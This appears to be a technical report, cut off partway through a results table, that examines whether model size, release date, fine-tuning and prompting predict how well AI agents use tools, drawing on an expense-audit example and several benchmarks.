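# Do model size and release date predict how well AI agents use tools?

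## What tool use, model size and release date mean

A language model on its own produces only text. In tool use, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and a program outside the model carries it out and returns the result as text. Such a request, known as a tool call, might search the web, run a calculation or change a file. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step until it reaches an answer.

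People choosing a model for such work usually know its rough size and release date, and many people assume that a larger or newer model will be a better agent. This assumption is hard to test because tool use involves several skills, and size and release date each stand for more than one thing.

### One expense claim, call by call

Suppose an employee claims $86.40 for a dinner, and an agent has to work out how much the company should pay. The agent has a spreadsheet of claims, a photograph of the receipt and the company's expenses policy. The task and tools come from *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark with an audit of this kind. The figures are made up.

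Before the agent starts, its harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and limits) gives the model a description of what each tool does and which arguments it takes. Arguments are values that the model has to fill in, such as a file name. To use a tool, the model writes a call. The harness then runs the tool; according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another call or its final answer.

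| Tool | Arguments | Result | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `document` | claims spreadsheet, row for this claim | Dinner, one person, $86.40 | Compare the amount with the receipt |
| `ocr` (reads text in an image) | receipt photograph | Wine 18.00; total 86.40; cash 100.00; change 13.60 | The total matches, but check whether the policy covers wine |
| `document` | policy file, search for "alcohol" | No payment for alcohol; limit of $75 a person on the rest | Take off the wine, then compare with the limit |
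| `calculator` | 86.40 − 18.00 | 68.40 | This is under $75, so approve it |
| `submit_answer` | approve $68.40 | Valid answer; the run ends | None |

The agent could also succeed by reading the policy before the receipt, looking at the photograph directly instead of extracting its text, or writing one short program that does the arithmetic for every claim in the spreadsheet. A fair test of agents has to accept all of these approaches.

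### The skills involved

Choosing a tool is the most visible skill. The agent has to choose `ocr` for a photograph and `document` for a policy file, and it must not call a tool that the harness never offered. The choice gets harder as the list of tools grows. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developers' guide, suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn as a rule of thumb.

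The agent also has to give the tool the right arguments, and a call with the wrong ones can still appear to succeed. If the agent runs `ocr` on the wrong photograph, it gets back a legible total from the wrong receipt. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), one language model wrote practice scenarios for seven sets of tools and another graded the calls in them. Among the flawed scenarios, wrong argument values were the most common fault by a wide margin. A grader that compares only tool names misses this fault, because the right tool appears in the right place.

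Sometimes an agent should not call a tool. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for grades when the model has a tool for searching a database of student records. The tool sounds relevant but cannot answer the question, and the model should say so. If the tool does fit but the user has left out a value it needs, the model should ask for that value instead of making one up. In the audit, an agent would face the same choice if someone asked whether the employee's manager had approved the dinner and none of its tools could access the approval records. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of spoken requests that reused the questions from *When2Call*, found that most models were more reliable when a call was necessary than when it was not.

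Models fail at tool use in different ways. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) contrasts Gemini 2.0 Thinking, which often refused a task, with Grok-4, which seldom refused but more often picked the wrong tool. Newer models have since replaced both, but two agents with the same overall score can still have opposite faults.

The order of tool calls matters when one call needs the output of another. Karumuri and colleagues describe calls as multi-step when each depends on the one before, and as multi-hop when they are independent but the agent has to combine their results. The audit has both kinds. The agent can open the three files in any order, or all at once, but it cannot do the subtraction until it knows the price of the wine and that the policy excludes it.

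The last skill, combining the results, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the agent reads all three files correctly. If it forgets to subtract the wine, it pays the limit of $75. If it applies the limit first and then subtracts the wine, it pays $57. Both payments are wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of the ways agents fail, describes one classification that gives misreading a tool's output its own category, alongside choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong input. *Agent Seer* has four tool-use scores, which cover whether a call was necessary, tool selection, ordering and arguments. None of them separately measures whether the agent misread the output. So two tests of tool use may measure different parts of it.

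### What tests ask for

The most common division is between single-turn and multi-turn tests, and *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses both. In a single-turn test, the user makes one request, and the grader either compares the resulting call with the expected argument names and types or runs the call to see whether it works (EvalScope, *BFCL v3* documentation). In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, and the grader checks the state of a simulated system after each exchange, for instance whether a file is in the right folder. Harder versions leave out an argument or a function the agent needs. The 2025 paper found that the leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and long chains of decisions remained open problems. A high single-turn score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do work like the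 audit.

The word "turn" is also ambiguous. The audit is a single-turn task if a turn means a message from the user, because the user writes only once. Many researchers who train agents also count each exchange with a tool as a turn, and by that count the audit has five. Readers therefore can't judge how long or difficult a task is from the label alone.

For professional work, it is more useful to distinguish tasks by whether their parts depend on one another. In a multi-component task, the answer is right only if several dependent parts (facts, rules, calculations, tool results) are each right and the agent combines them correctly. The audit is one example. Its parts are the claimed amount, the total on the receipt, the price of the wine, the two rules in the policy and the order in which those rules apply. A mistake in almost any of them changes the payment, so small error rates compound.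 Looking up the weather in ten cities takes twice as many calls, but no lookup depends on another, and the other nine forecasts are still useful if one is wrong. This report uses "multi-component" for what various papers call multi-step, compositional or nested tasks, though the papers define these slightly differently.

### Parameter count

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so a 4B model has four billion. A model with more parameters can store more facts and patterns, but it is more expensive to train and run.

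A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), so one figure is enough to describe its size. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. These models have a total parameter count, which includes every block, and an active parameter count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token. The two counts can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues list Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2,800B total and 104B active parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash at 309B and 15B. Some developers put both figures in the model's name. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, has 122B parameters, of which 10B are active.

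A model's total parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs, and its active count largely determines how much computation it uses per token. At one byte per parameter, the Qwen model needs about 122 gigabytes, which can fit on a single server, while Kimi-K3 needs about 2,800. Both could be called "100B models", Qwen by its total count and Kimi-K3 by its active count, but they require very different hardware. A size given without a qualifier normally means the total.

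Outsiders can check these figures only for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and count them. A closed model runs on its developer's own machines and customers see only its output, so its size is public only if the developer publishes it. Most developers don't publish it. The figure would help competitors estimate what the model costs to train and serve, and customers can use the product without it. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Of the 27 models that Liu and colleagues tested in late 2026, only nine had published counts that they could compare. For the others, people guess the size from price, speed and product tier names, all of which also depend on other things.

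The effect of size is easiest to see within a model family, which is a group of models from one developer that share a name and generation and usually come in several sizes. Models in a family tend to have similar training data and methods, so size is more likely to explain a difference between two of them than a difference between, say, a Qwen model and a Kimi model.

### Release date

If newer models use tools better, the cause must be something developers changed between releases, not the release date itself. At least four changes could explain the improvement.

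Most obviously, a later release date usually means newer training data. A model trained on recent documentation can use the current names and arguments of common software functions. One trained on older data may write calls that worked two years ago but no longer work.

Training specifically for tool use has changed more. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides this history into three overlapping periods. In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly used instructions to get existing models to use tools. In 2023 and 2024, they began to train models on examples of tool use. Toolformer, an early example, inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, which produced training examples with very little human labelling. Since 2024, the emphasis has moved to reinforcement learning,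 in which a model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers also train models to use particular tools. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own versions of a few common tools, and that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

Reasoning training began at about the same time. It rewards the model for correct answers to hard problems, and the model learns to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. An agent with this training can work out that the wine must be subtracted before the limit is applied, where an earlier model might have given a number without working through the steps.

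The last candidate is longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once. An agent's context fills up with its earlier calls, their results and, as OpenAI points out, the descriptions of its tools. GPT-3, released in 2020, could take in about 2,000 tokens, less than the length of a single long policy document. By 2024, Google was selling access to a model that could take in a million.

These changes often arrive together, so release date is a convenient predictor of tool use but does little to explain it. The changes can also happen without a change in size. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has the same published parameter counts as Kimi-K3 but solves more of the tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. A recent release date doesn't guarantee all four changes, since a developer can release a small, cheap model today with little training for tools.

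### Fine-tuning and prompting

A buyer can still change how a chosen model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen data so that its weights change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, which for the audit might be several hundred claims that an experienced accountant had worked through call by call. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the claims itself, and training makes the actions that led to correct payments more likely. This can teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, which imitation does poorly, but when a run of forty calls ends in the wrong payment, it is hard to determine which call caused the error. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, while customers of a closed model depend on whatever fine-tuning service its developer offers.

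Prompting changes what the model reads without changing its weights. A prompt can include an instruction such as "take off alcohol before applying the limit", a worked example, or a request to write a plan before the first tool call. Prompting is cheap, and a company can revise the prompt as soon as its policy changes. However, Hu and colleagues note that the model has to reread the instructions on every run, which takes time and tokens, and that its behaviour tends to be less stable in long tasks. OpenAI also warns that adding examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models. Prompt optimisation uses a program to write the instructions, test many versions on sample tasks and keep the ones that score best.

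Two questions remain, and the evidence for them is mostly separate. The first is whether larger and newer models use tools better, and whether size still predicts how well they do so among models of the same date. The second is whether fine-tuning and better prompts can bring a model of about 100B parameters to the standard of specialised professional work. A task in that work resembles the expense audit but has many more parts, and finding the right rule may be the hardest of them. The second question matters most to a hospital, bank or law firm that wants to keep its records on its own machines and so cannot simply rent the largest model on the market.

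## Experiments that compare sizes within one model family

In an ideal test of size, a developer would train one design at several sizes on the same data and change nothing else. Doing this with models good enough to act as agents is too expensive for most researchers, so they compare models that a developer has already released as a family. If they run these models on the same tasks with the same harness, size is the most obvious remaining difference.

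### What still differs within a family

Developers often train small models by distillation, which means teaching them to imitate a larger model's outputs. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models this way, using the largest ones as teachers. A 4B Qwen3 model therefore gets some of its skill from a model many times its size, and the gap between the two is probably smaller than if each had been trained separately.

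Training data per parameter varies too. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on roughly 36 trillion tokens, or about 9,000 tokens per parameter for the 4B model and 1,100 for the 32B model. The small model's extra training relative to its size again narrows the gap. Google trained its smaller Gemma 3 models on less data, with 4 trillion tokens for the 4B model, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. Moving from 4B to 12B triples both the data and the parameters, so the extra data may contribute as much to a higher score as the extra parameters do.

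The architecture can also change between sizes in a family. Qwen3 has a dense 32B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model with only 3B active parameters, fewer than the family's 4B model.

### Early results

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, ran one of the first tests of how model size affects tool use. They fine-tuned four GPT-2 models, with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, on text that contained useful tool calls. The tools were a question-answering system, a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. They tested each model on factual statements, arithmetic problems and general questions, with tool calls switched on and off.

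The two smallest models scored about the same with and without tools. Tools began to help at around 775 million parameters. The exception was Wikipedia search, which helped even the small models on general questions, perhaps because it is easy to use. As the models grew, they answered more questions without tools, but they also used the tools better, so the benefit from tools remained large. It was still large for GPT-J, a 6.7B model from a different developer that extends the series but isn't part of the family.

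This threshold applies to a very simple kind of tool use. Schick and colleagues allowed one call per question, and their training data had no examples in which one tool's output became another's input. The expense audit requires far more than the ability to make one calculator call.

In *Planning, Creation, Usage*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) introduced UltraTool, a benchmark that splits tool use into six parts, including planning, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. They tested open-weight models with about 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. On the English version, Llama 2 scored 8.9%, 35.1% and 51.9% from smallest to largest, and first-generation Qwen scored 30.3%, 36.2% and 62.9%. Vicuna and Baichuan2, each tested at two sizes, also scored higher at the larger size.

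Some of this improvement seems to have come from formatting. Size made little difference to Llama 2's planning scores, which were 65.4, 68.5 and 69.7, and the models wrote those plans in ordinary text. They had to write tool arguments in JSON, a strict data format, and Llama 2's score for these rose with size from 2.1 to 26.4 to 43.4. Huang and colleagues also found that models that produced more valid JSON had higher overall scores. A small model of that period could often describe what to do but couldn't write it in a form that a program would accept. UltraTool's tools were only descriptions that never ran, so the benchmark couldn't test whether a model would recover after an error message.

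Even in 2024, larger models didn't always outrank smaller ones from other families. Mistral-7B scored 54.8% on the English version, higher than Llama 2 70B, which is ten times its size.

### Newer experiments with Qwen models

Among recent experiments, the largest effect of size appeared in web research, where an agent may make dozens of searches before it answers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, built the AgentFounder research agents from Qwen3 models. They trained the models further on synthetic examples of planning and tool use, then fine-tuned them on records of agents at work. Average accuracy rose from 20.4% at 1B to 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B.

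The score rose by roughly six points for each doubling of total parameters, at both steps up in size. But the 30B model uses a mixture-of-experts design with 3B active parameters, so between 4B and 30B the score rose by 16 points while the computation per token fell slightly. If size caused that improvement, the total parameter count mattered rather than the active count. The change of design could also have caused it, and three models are too few to tell which did.

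The same experiment shows that comparing sizes across developers can be misleading. AgentFounder-30B outscored DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%), which have about 670B and 1,000B total parameters, but Su and colleagues had trained it specifically for web research. On ACEBench, a more general test of tool use, it scored 70.0 against 67.2 for the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size, a much smaller gain than it made in web research.

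Su and colleagues also tested two ordinary Qwen3 models, without AgentFounder's training, for comparison. The smaller had 30B total parameters (3B active) and the larger had 235B (22B active). The larger model scored higher on all nine benchmarks for which both have scores. Its lead ranged from 1.8 points on the English version of BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, to 15.9 on the Chinese version. On GAIA, which requires several steps of research and reasoning, the smaller model scored 35.9 and the larger 45.6. Both models failed nearly every question on English BrowseComp, scoring 0.5% and 2.3%, so the narrow lead there is weak evidence about the effect of size.

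Size matters much less for single calls. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GENESISFUNC*, tested Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B on the single-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard. Accuracy rose steadily but only slightly with size. From 8B to 32B, it went from 88.6% to 89.9% on questions written by BFCL's developers and from 77.8% to 81.1% on those contributed by users. The 32B model did worse than the 8B model on user questions that need several different functions at once, scoring 66.7% against 75.0%, but BFCL has only 24 of these questions, so the difference is two answers.

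Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned each size on about 4,500 synthetic conversations. Every size improved, and the larger models kept their lead. Half an hour of training on one GPU raised the 8B model's scores to 93.3% and 83.8%, a larger gain than quadrupling the parameters gave. The training conversations used BFCL's tools but not its test questions, so BFCL favours the fine-tuned models. The 8B model also improved on two benchmarks with other tools, but Xu and colleagues tested the full range of sizes only on BFCL.

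*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller comparison, between Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, using AuditKIT, a software library it introduced for testing models. Each model answered 100 questions from each of five BFCL categories. In each of the four categories that required a call, the number of answers with every call correct was the same for both models or differed by one. Nearly all calls from both models fitted the tool's description, so formatting was no longer an obstacle.

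The fifth category contains requests that none of the available tools can answer. The 7B model correctly made no call on 59 of these and the 14B model on 71. This fits the finding in *From Text to Voice* that most models are less reliable when they should not call a tool. But the 95% intervals, about 49–68% and 61–79%, overlap, and two equally good models would differ by this much about 8% of the time. This difference is also the largest of the five, so it is more likely to be due to chance than one picked in advance. Arora and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

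A 7B and a 14B model can score about the same on a benchmark of single calls, while a benchmark of long research tasks shows clear differences between sizes. This is partly because single-turn scores are already close to the maximum, and partly because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time completes 20 dependent calls without an error only about 36% of the time, compared with about 67% for an agent that gets each call right 98% of the time.

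### Twenty-two models on 115 tasks

The widest comparison of this kind is in *Herding CATs* (Agostino and D'Souza, 2026). The paper mainly describes a way to set up teams of agents with plain text files. To test it, Agostino and D'Souza ran 22 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 0.6B to 35B parameters, on ordinary computers. Each model attempted 115 practical tasks, such as editing files, searching the web and writing scripts, and a command then checked whether the right files were in place.

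A model had 360 seconds for each task and up to five retries, with the error message from the last attempt to guide it. The score therefore measures eventual success, though about 80% of successes came on the first attempt. There was one run for each model and task, 2,530 in all. Agostino and D'Souza report these scores:

| Family | Score at each listed size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 10%; 2B: 63%; 4B: 58%; 9B: 78%; 35B: 88% |
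| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 4%; 1.7B: 28%; 4B: 73%; 8B: 65%; 30B: 81% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 26%; 12B: 58%; 27B: 57% |
| Mistral | 3B: 43%; 24B: 54% |
| Llama | 3B: 15%; 8B: 43% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B: 5%; 13B: 32% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 9B: 80% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 73% |
| Phi-4 | 14B: 44% |

In the paper's results, Qwen3's score drops between 4B and 8B, Qwen3.5's between 2B and 4B, and Gemma 3's very slightly between 12B and 27B. These drops contradict the paper's description of scaling within families as "monotonic", meaning that each larger model does at least as well as the one before it.

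### Whether the reversals exceed chance

Each of the 115 tasks is worth almost a percentage point, and two equally capable models would rarely get identical scores. A simple test treats each model's results as a separate sample from a large pool of similar tasks and estimates how often equally capable models would differ by at least the observed amount.

| Reversal | Tasks solved | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
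|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | 84 to 75 | About 20% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B to 4B | 72 to 67 | About 50% |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 67 to 65 | About 79% |

None of the three gaps is close to statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At scores around 65%, a gap would need to be about 14 tasks, or 12 percentage points, to be significant.

This test ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. It would not change the result for Qwen3.5 or Gemma 3. Even if the only disagreements were five tasks that the 2B model solved and the 4B model failed, equal models would produce a split that lopsided 6% of the time. The Qwen3 gap of nine tasks could be statistically significant, but only if the two models disagreed on at most 17 of the 115 tasks. Two unrelated models with these scores would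 disagree on about 49. Models from one family probably disagree on fewer, but 17 would be remarkably few.

The six families with more than one model give 13 steps from one size to the next. Scores rise in ten of these steps and fall in three. By the same simple test, eight of the rises are too large to put down to chance, while chance could explain each of the falls. Size clearly helps in these results, and the falls don't show that a larger model is worse (later experiments make a stronger case for that on other tasks). However, the results don't show that scores rise smoothly with size. Six of the eight clear improvements start from a model of 4B or smaller, and Qwen3's gain from 4B to 30B is only nine tasks, which chance could also explain.

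If the Qwen3 reversal is real, something other than size may have caused it. A dense 8B model takes longer to write each token than a 4B one, so it is more likely to run out of time on an ordinary computer. Alibaba also released an updated 4B model in August 2025 without a matching 8B update. If Agostino and D'Souza downloaded that version, the models they compared differ in release date as well as size. The table's Llama models come from versions 3.2 and 3.1, and its two Mistral models belong to different product lines, so the models in those "families" differ in more than size.

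### Results by type of task

Pass rates varied widely by type of task. Averaged over the models, they were about 80% for file operations, 75% for shell commands, 55% for web search, 30% for writing scripts and 20% for delegation, in which one agent hands work to another. Delegation was the hardest category for every model. Across model families, tasks that needed several steps of reasoning were generally harder than tasks that needed one correct call. The 115 tasks cover 13 categories, about nine each, so a single task can change a model's score in a category by about 11 percentage points.

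Retries helped most with web search (about 20 percentage points) and least with delegation (about three). Agostino and D'Souza suggest that the record of earlier failures may hinder a new attempt, and that an agent should sometimes start again with an empty context. They also found that models that succeeded more often on the first attempt tended to gain more from retries (a correlation of about 0.5), perhaps because a weak model can't learn from the error message.

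Models with higher scores also made more tool calls per task (a correlation of about 0.7), but time spent was only weakly related to score. The extra calls may be a result of success, since a model that gets past the first step of a task has more calls left to make. Making a model call tools more often therefore might not improve its score.

### Family against size

Agostino and D'Souza conclude that models differ more between families than within them, and their scores support this for models of 4B and above. Models listed at 7B to 9B range from 5% for OLMo 2 to 78% for Qwen3.5, even without GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3 at 4B beats Gemma 3 at 27B by 19 tasks, far more than chance would explain. Among the 16 models of at least 4B, family membership accounts for about 79% of the variation in scores, although this share is somewhat inflated because five of the families have only one model in this group.

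The conclusion does not hold when the six smaller models are included. About two-thirds of the variation then lies within families, mainly because the smallest Qwen models solve almost nothing and the largest solve more than 80% of the tasks. Once a model is large enough to do the tasks at all, its family matters more than its size. That minimum size also depends on the family. Agostino and D'Souza write that models below 3B can't reliably fill in arguments or put steps in order, yet Qwen3.5 at 2B solved 63% of the tasks, more than any Gemma, Mistral or Llama model they tested.

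GLM-4.7-Flash, which scored 80%, is a 30B mixture-of-experts model with 3B active parameters, according to the model card from its developer, Z.ai. The table mistakenly lists it at 9B, where that score would make it the best model in its class. It should be compared with the Qwen3 model of the same total and active size, which scored 81%.

Agostino and D'Souza attribute the differences between families to training for tool use. That is a likely cause, and AgentFounder shows how much such training can help at a fixed size. But Agostino and D'Souza didn't vary the training, and the model families they compared also differ in release date. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which are among the weakest for their size, came out in 2024, while Qwen3.5, which has the highest score, came out in 2026.

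## Comparisons across many released models

Someone choosing a model for an agent usually compares several developers' models, which differ in size, release date, training and price all at once. Tests of many released models show how well size and date predict tool use across such a varied group. They reveal less about causes than experiments within one model family, but they can include closed models, which those experiments leave out.

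### How TAE-Bench works

The expense audit comes from TAE-Bench, the main recent comparison of this kind. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for 27 models on 191 tasks, with one scored run per model per task. The tasks come from finance, law, science, engineering and several other fields, and the agents work with documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code.

Many developers offer their own agent software, which could help or hinder their models. Liu and colleagues instead ran every model in the same open-source harness. They switched off its built-in tools and supplied 27 of their own. For each task, all the models had the same instructions, files and limits on time and tool calls. A program checked the final answer or files and gave no partial credit.

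In the 148 routine tasks, the agent applies given rules or a standard method, as in the audit. In the 43 strategy tasks, it must also infer something it wasn't told, such as which holiday calendar explains the working hours in a spreadsheet.

Each task has an evidence graph, a network of the facts, rules and intermediate results that an agent might need. Three people solved each task independently, and the team merged their findings and recorded which findings support others. In one audit, for example, a receipt and the company's rule on alcohol together support classifying a claim as alcohol. Software compares the agent's calls with the graph. Whichever tool the agent used, the software credits a call that uncovers something new or prepares for a later call that does, and marks the rest as redundant, repeated or failed.

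The graph separates models with the same accuracy, though it doesn't affect accuracy itself. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, the most of any model. Astra averaged 26 calls on these tasks and Kimi 62. In successful runs, about 52% of Astra's calls earned credit, compared with 34% of Kimi's. Liu and colleagues also compared 22 pairs of models from the same company whose accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. In 19 of the pairs, the more accurate model made fewer calls on the tasks that both solved.

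### Predicting accuracy from size

The nine models with comparable published parameter counts range from 309B to 2,800B total parameters. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating these models' accuracy to the logarithm of their total parameter count. The logarithm makes every doubling count equally, whether from 400B to 800B or from 1,200B to 2,400B.

A line fitted to the published scores rises by about 5.8 percentage points per doubling. This is close to the six points per doubling for the AgentFounder web research models, but the tasks are so different that the match may be a coincidence. The slope is also uncertain because it is based on only nine models, with a 95% interval from about two to nine points.

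R², the usual measure of how well such a line fits, is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, with variation measured by squared distance from the average score. It would be 1 if the line passed through every score and 0 if the line did no better than giving every model the average. For these nine models it is 0.677, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy.

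That figure flatters the line, because the same nine scores determined where the line went. Each model pulls the line towards itself, and with so few models the pull is strong. Liu and colleagues therefore also removed one model at a time, fitted the line to the other eight and predicted the missing score. R² fell to 0.433. Repeating the calculation gives these predictions:

| Model | Total parameters | Actual accuracy | Predicted from the other eight |
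|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 309B | 55.5% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 66.0% | 55.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428B | 58.6% | 61.2% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428B | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,020B | 70.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400B | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen4-Max | 2,400B | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2,800B | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2,800B | 84.8% | 73.8% |

The line's typical error (root mean square) is 5.4 percentage points when it is fitted to all nine scores and 7.2 when it predicts a model left out of the fit. Guessing the nine-model average every time would give an error of 9.5 points. Knowing a new model's size therefore reduces the typical error by about a quarter, to about 14 of the 191 tasks. Size is useful for making a rough shortlist but not for choosing between two similar models.

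The predictions are furthest off for the two Kimi models and GLM-5.3-Flash. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 162 tasks and Kimi-K3, which is the same size, solved 131, so no formula based on size alone could predict both scores. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 20 more tasks than MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which is almost the same size.

The nine models come from five companies and have only six different total sizes, so they provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated models would. But the trend doesn't depend on any one company. When each company is left out in turn, predictions typically miss by about 6.4 points. Only one pair of models differs in size within the same generation of a family. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters as MiMo-V2.6-Flash, solved 135 tasks, while Flash solved 106.

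The other 18 models include all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, which had the two highest overall scores, are among these 18, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they fit the line. The line starts at 309B, so it can't be used to predict how models of about 100B would score.

### Routine and strategy tasks

All 27 models did worse on strategy tasks than on routine ones, by 25.0 to 58.2 percentage points (median 40.9). They also made more calls on the strategy tasks.

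| Model | Routine | Strategy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 65.1% | 28.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 60.5% | 32.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 51.2% | 42.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 34.9% | 40.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.4% | 20.9% | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 60.5% | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 53.5% | 33.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.9% | 41.9% | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.9% | 20.9% | 44.0 |
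| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.7% | 25.6% | 52.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.8% | 39.5% | 44.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.9% | 23.3% | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 16.3% | 33.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 65.1% | 25.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 78.4% | 34.9% | 43.5 |
| Qwen4-Max | 87.8% | 46.5% | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.7% | 41.9% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 81.8% | 32.6% | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 41.9% | 39.2 |
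| Hunyuan hy4 | 80.4% | 39.5% | 40.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 76.4% | 30.2% | 46.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 83.8% | 25.6% | 58.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 66.2% | 18.6% | 47.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.2% | 32.6% | 33.6 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 65.5% | 20.9% | 44.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Lite | 51.4% | 11.6% | 39.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 48.0% | 7.0% | 41.0 |

A narrow gap between routine and strategy scores doesn't always mean that a model did well. Sonnet 5.5 has the narrowest gap because it did poorly on routine tasks, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro has almost the same gap but scored more than 23 points higher in both groups. The mix of tasks also affects the ranking. Three OpenAI models each solved 138 of the 148 routine tasks and differ only in their strategy scores. MiMo-V2.6-Pro equalled Gemini 4 Argon on routine tasks but solved 11 strategy tasks to Argon's 17.

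Several results go against what a buyer would expect from the models' names. Anthropic sells Haiku as smaller and cheaper than Sonnet, yet Haiku 5.5 solved 115 routine tasks and Sonnet 5.5 solved 99. Sonnet did better on strategy tasks, solving 18 to Haiku's 11. By the test used earlier for the Qwen reversals, equally good models would differ this much about 4% of the time on the routine tasks and 11% on the strategy tasks, so Haiku's lead is probably real and Sonnet's is less certain. On this evidence, a company that only wanted to audit expenses would do better with the cheaper model.

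Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, on both routine and strategy tasks. Flash is Google's cheaper tier, so seven months of development more than made up for the difference in tier. Its lead of 28 routine tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead of three strategy tasks could be.

ByteDance's Doubao Lite also beat Doubao Pro from the same generation, by 81 tasks to 74 overall. Equally capable models would differ by that much almost half the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that the Lite model is better. Still, paying for the higher tier brought no visible benefit on these tasks.

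None of these three companies publishes the sizes of the models involved, and tier names are only a rough guide to size. These cases are exceptions to the rule that a higher tier is better, but the higher-tier models may not have been the larger ones.

Models released a short time apart can differ more in performance than models released further apart. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and documented GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 160 tasks, and GPT-6 Sol solved 126. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash solved six fewer tasks than the earlier MiniMax-M3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

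### Size with and without search tools

A larger model may score higher because it uses tools better or because it remembers more facts and needs tools less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *EvoBrowseComp* by writing questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026, so a model trained before those facts appeared has to find them. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Each question links several facts, usually from at least three websites. People with a web browser and a two-hour limit solved 22% of a sample.

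Wang and colleagues gave each model a search tool and a tool for reading web pages, then tested it again without either. Among the models were four sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Qwen3.5 model | English, with tools | English, without | Chinese, with tools | Chinese, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B (dense) | 25.0% | 2.8% | 18.6% | 4.5% |
| 35B (3B active) | 29.2% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| 122B (10B active) | 29.2% | 2.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
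| 397B (17B active) | 42.0% | 2.9% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

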